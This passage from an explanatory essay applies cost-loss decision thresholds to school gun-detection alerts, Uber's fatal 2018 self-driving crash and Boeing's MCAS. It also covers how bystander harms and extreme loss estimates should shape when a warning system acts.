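A student injured by the gunman sued Omnilert and the installer on 1 May 2026. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, the suit alleges that Omnilert marketed the system as able to detect firearms "before a shot is fired". It is for the court to decide whether that was misleading. One missed shooting and one mistaken detention can't establish an error rate, and Undark cites researchers who say there is little or no evidence that such systems have prevented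 shootings in real schools. A district that wants to compare the cost with the benefit can therefore estimate the false-alarm share only roughly and has almost no idea of H.

### Uber: a second spent checking

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had held back from acting on a strong warning, whereas the error at Kenwood was to act on a weak one. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on the crash in 2019.

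The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. A feature called action suppression then blocked hard braking for one second, to give the system time to check whether the hazard was real or the human safety driver time to take over.

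Uber had added the delay because the software often detected hazards that weren't there, and sudden braking for no reason is itself dangerous. In the cost model, Uber had chosen to check before acting. But the check used up five-sixths of the remaining time, so Uber got the cost of waiting wrong. A one-second delay may be reasonable when an obstacle is five seconds away, but the delay should shrink as the time to impact does.

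The software also treated a partly avoidable loss as if nothing could reduce it. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it alerted the driver and slowed the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. A simple calculation suggests that braking at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest the software allowed, from the moment it recognised the emergency would have slowed the car from about 43 mph to about 15 mph by the time it hit her. Brakes take time to build up force, so the actual impact speed would have been higher, but a slower impact is much less likely to kill.

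Uber relied on the safety driver to catch what the software missed. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and weak supervision of drivers, and noted that people who monitor an automated system tend to become inattentive. A safety driver who almost never has to intervene will miss hazards at an unknown rate, and that rate is likely to rise the longer nothing happens.

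Volvo, which built the car, had fitted it with emergency braking, but Uber switched that off whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash for the NTSB with its braking system on. The car avoided the woman in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber removed the suppression feature after the crash.

### MCAS: the cost of a false activation

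Boeing's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) is a controller whose protective action could destroy the aircraft. Boeing installed it on the 737 MAX because its larger engines changed how the plane handled when the nose was high. If a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

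On 29 October 2018, one sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 gave readings about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

The original design would make sense if a false activation were a minor nuisance. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement and correct it, so it classed the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". American certification rules allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. They also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its 2019 report that Boeing's assumptions about pilots followed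 industry guidelines but proved wrong, and that these assumptions had led Boeing and the regulator to accept the reliance on one sensor.

The NTSB explained in a 2019 report how the tests had missed the problem. Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the tail move without warning, but it had not simulated the failed sensor that would cause such a movement. On the real flights, the false reading also shook the pilots' control columns and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to work out which of several alarms to deal with first.

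C was therefore the wrong term. When people have to undo a false action, its average cost depends on how often they fail. Suppose a false activation costs 1 if the crew recovers and 10,000 if the plane is lost:

| Share of crews that fail to recover | Average cost of a false activation |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 101 |

A simulator test in which a few dozen crews all recovered could not distinguish the first row from the last, because by the rule of three, 30 recoveries out of 30 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The evening before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moved the tail, and landed safely. Pilots could recover, as had been assumed, but the cost estimate depended on how often they would.

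Boeing's revised version compares both sensors and stays inactive if they disagree by too much. It also acts only once for each high reading and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. The comparison makes false activations rarer, and the other limits make each one less harmful. Similarly, a plant's engineers should ask what a false shutdown does in the worst case, such as during a restart, before they set C to 1.

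### Costs that fall on other people

The operator of a warning system may count the costs it pays and leave out those that others pay. Suppose that an action costs the operator C, and that it also does harm X to bystanders whenever the alarm is false. Acting costs C + (1−p)X on average and ignoring the alarm costs pL, so the action threshold rises from C/L to

p > (C + X)/(L + X)

Suppose sending armed police to a school uses police time worth 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000 units if the threat is real. Sending them is then justified when the chance of a real threat is above 0.1%, so an alert with a 1% chance of being real easily justifies it. If holding innocent students at gunpoint adds 20 units of harm, the threshold rises to 2.1% and the same alert no longer justifies sending police. These numbers are invented, but they show that the decision can depend on a harm that budgets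 leave out.

The harm at Kenwood lasted longer than the search. The students have flashbacks, nightmares and anxiety, according to their lawyer in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. There was also a small chance that an officer would shoot someone. The complaint quotes an officer thanking the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". X should include the probability of a shooting multiplied by the loss it would cause.

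Omnilert said in a statement to WMAR-2 News that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That is a good reason for a low trigger level if a false alert only leads someone to look at a picture, but a poor one if false alerts sometimes bring armed police.

A controller can also act too rarely if its cost estimates leave out harm to other people. Every needless stop inconvenienced Uber and its passengers, but the risk of stopping late fell on pedestrians. An analyst can find such gaps by listing who is harmed in each of the four outcomes. To estimate X, the analyst could ask parents how many mistaken armed searches they would accept to stop one real gun.

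Lawsuits can make those responsible pay for some of this harm. Omnilert now faces one suit over a false alarm and another over a miss. If only victims of misses could sue, a vendor would have a financial reason to flag everything. But courts are slow, and a settlement years later comes too late to help a controller decide what to do now.

Money and staff used for a warning system can't be used to help people in other ways. Baltimore County's contract is worth $2.6 million over three years. According to Futurism, David Riedman, who runs a database of American school shootings, told a reporter that such money could have paid for a counsellor. It is unclear whether a counsellor would prevent more harm, but that comparison should be part of the decision to buy the system.

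### When the assumed loss is enormous

A large enough L makes almost any alarm worth acting on. Even when the plant's sensor is silent, there is about a 1 in 19,600 chance of a leak. If an operator assumes that a leak costs more than 19,600 times as much as a shutdown, the controller should keep the plant shut whether the alarm sounds or not. The operator's guess at L then determines the decision, and the sensor has no influence on it.

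Acting on small probabilities is defensible. The cost-loss rule has no minimum probability, and adding one can exclude risks that accumulate. An operator who ignores every risk below 1 in 1,000 would ignore a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster in each shift, even though the chance over 1,000 shifts is almost 10%. Many sensible precautions, such as seat belts and fire doors, protect against events that will probably never happen to the person paying for them. Critics who dismiss a warning only because it is probably false make the same mistake as a plant controller that waits until a hazard is 50% likely before acting.

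The stronger criticism is that nobody can check an extreme estimate of the loss L against past events, and the hazard with the largest product of probability and loss will often be the one whose analyst made the largest mistake. This is the optimizer's curse again. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes a charity evaluator who doubts a claim that one use of money has astronomical expected value, and the essay concludes that some scepticism is justified.

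The shrinkage formula can take this scepticism so far that a more extravagant claim changes the answer less. Suppose similar precautions have true values that average 10, with a standard deviation of 10, and that each estimate's error is as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 100 then shrinks to about 10.9, while an estimate of a million shrinks to almost exactly 10. This result depends on the normal distribution, under which a true value of a million is practically impossible. Accident losses aren't normally distributed, since a few disasters can account for most of the total. An operator should therefore shrink an extreme estimate towards a realistic record of rare disasters, which may leave L very large.

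It also helps to ask whether the action could cause a disaster of its own. If acting prevents a loss L that has probability p, but brings about an equally large loss with probability q, acting is worthwhile when

(p − q)L > C

As L grows, C matters less, and the rule approaches p > q. A huge loss then justifies only the precautions that make disaster less likely overall. MCAS fails this test when its only evidence comes from a faulty sensor, because the dive it commands is more dangerous than the stall it is meant to prevent. Sending armed police can also fail the test, since mistaken police shootings and school shootings both kill people.

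If 1% of alerts are real, the case for sending armed officers depends on the uncertain values of L, X and q, but the case for checking the image hardly does. At two minutes per review, finding one real threat takes a little over three hours of staff time, which is well worth spending if there is any reasonable chance of preventing a shooting.
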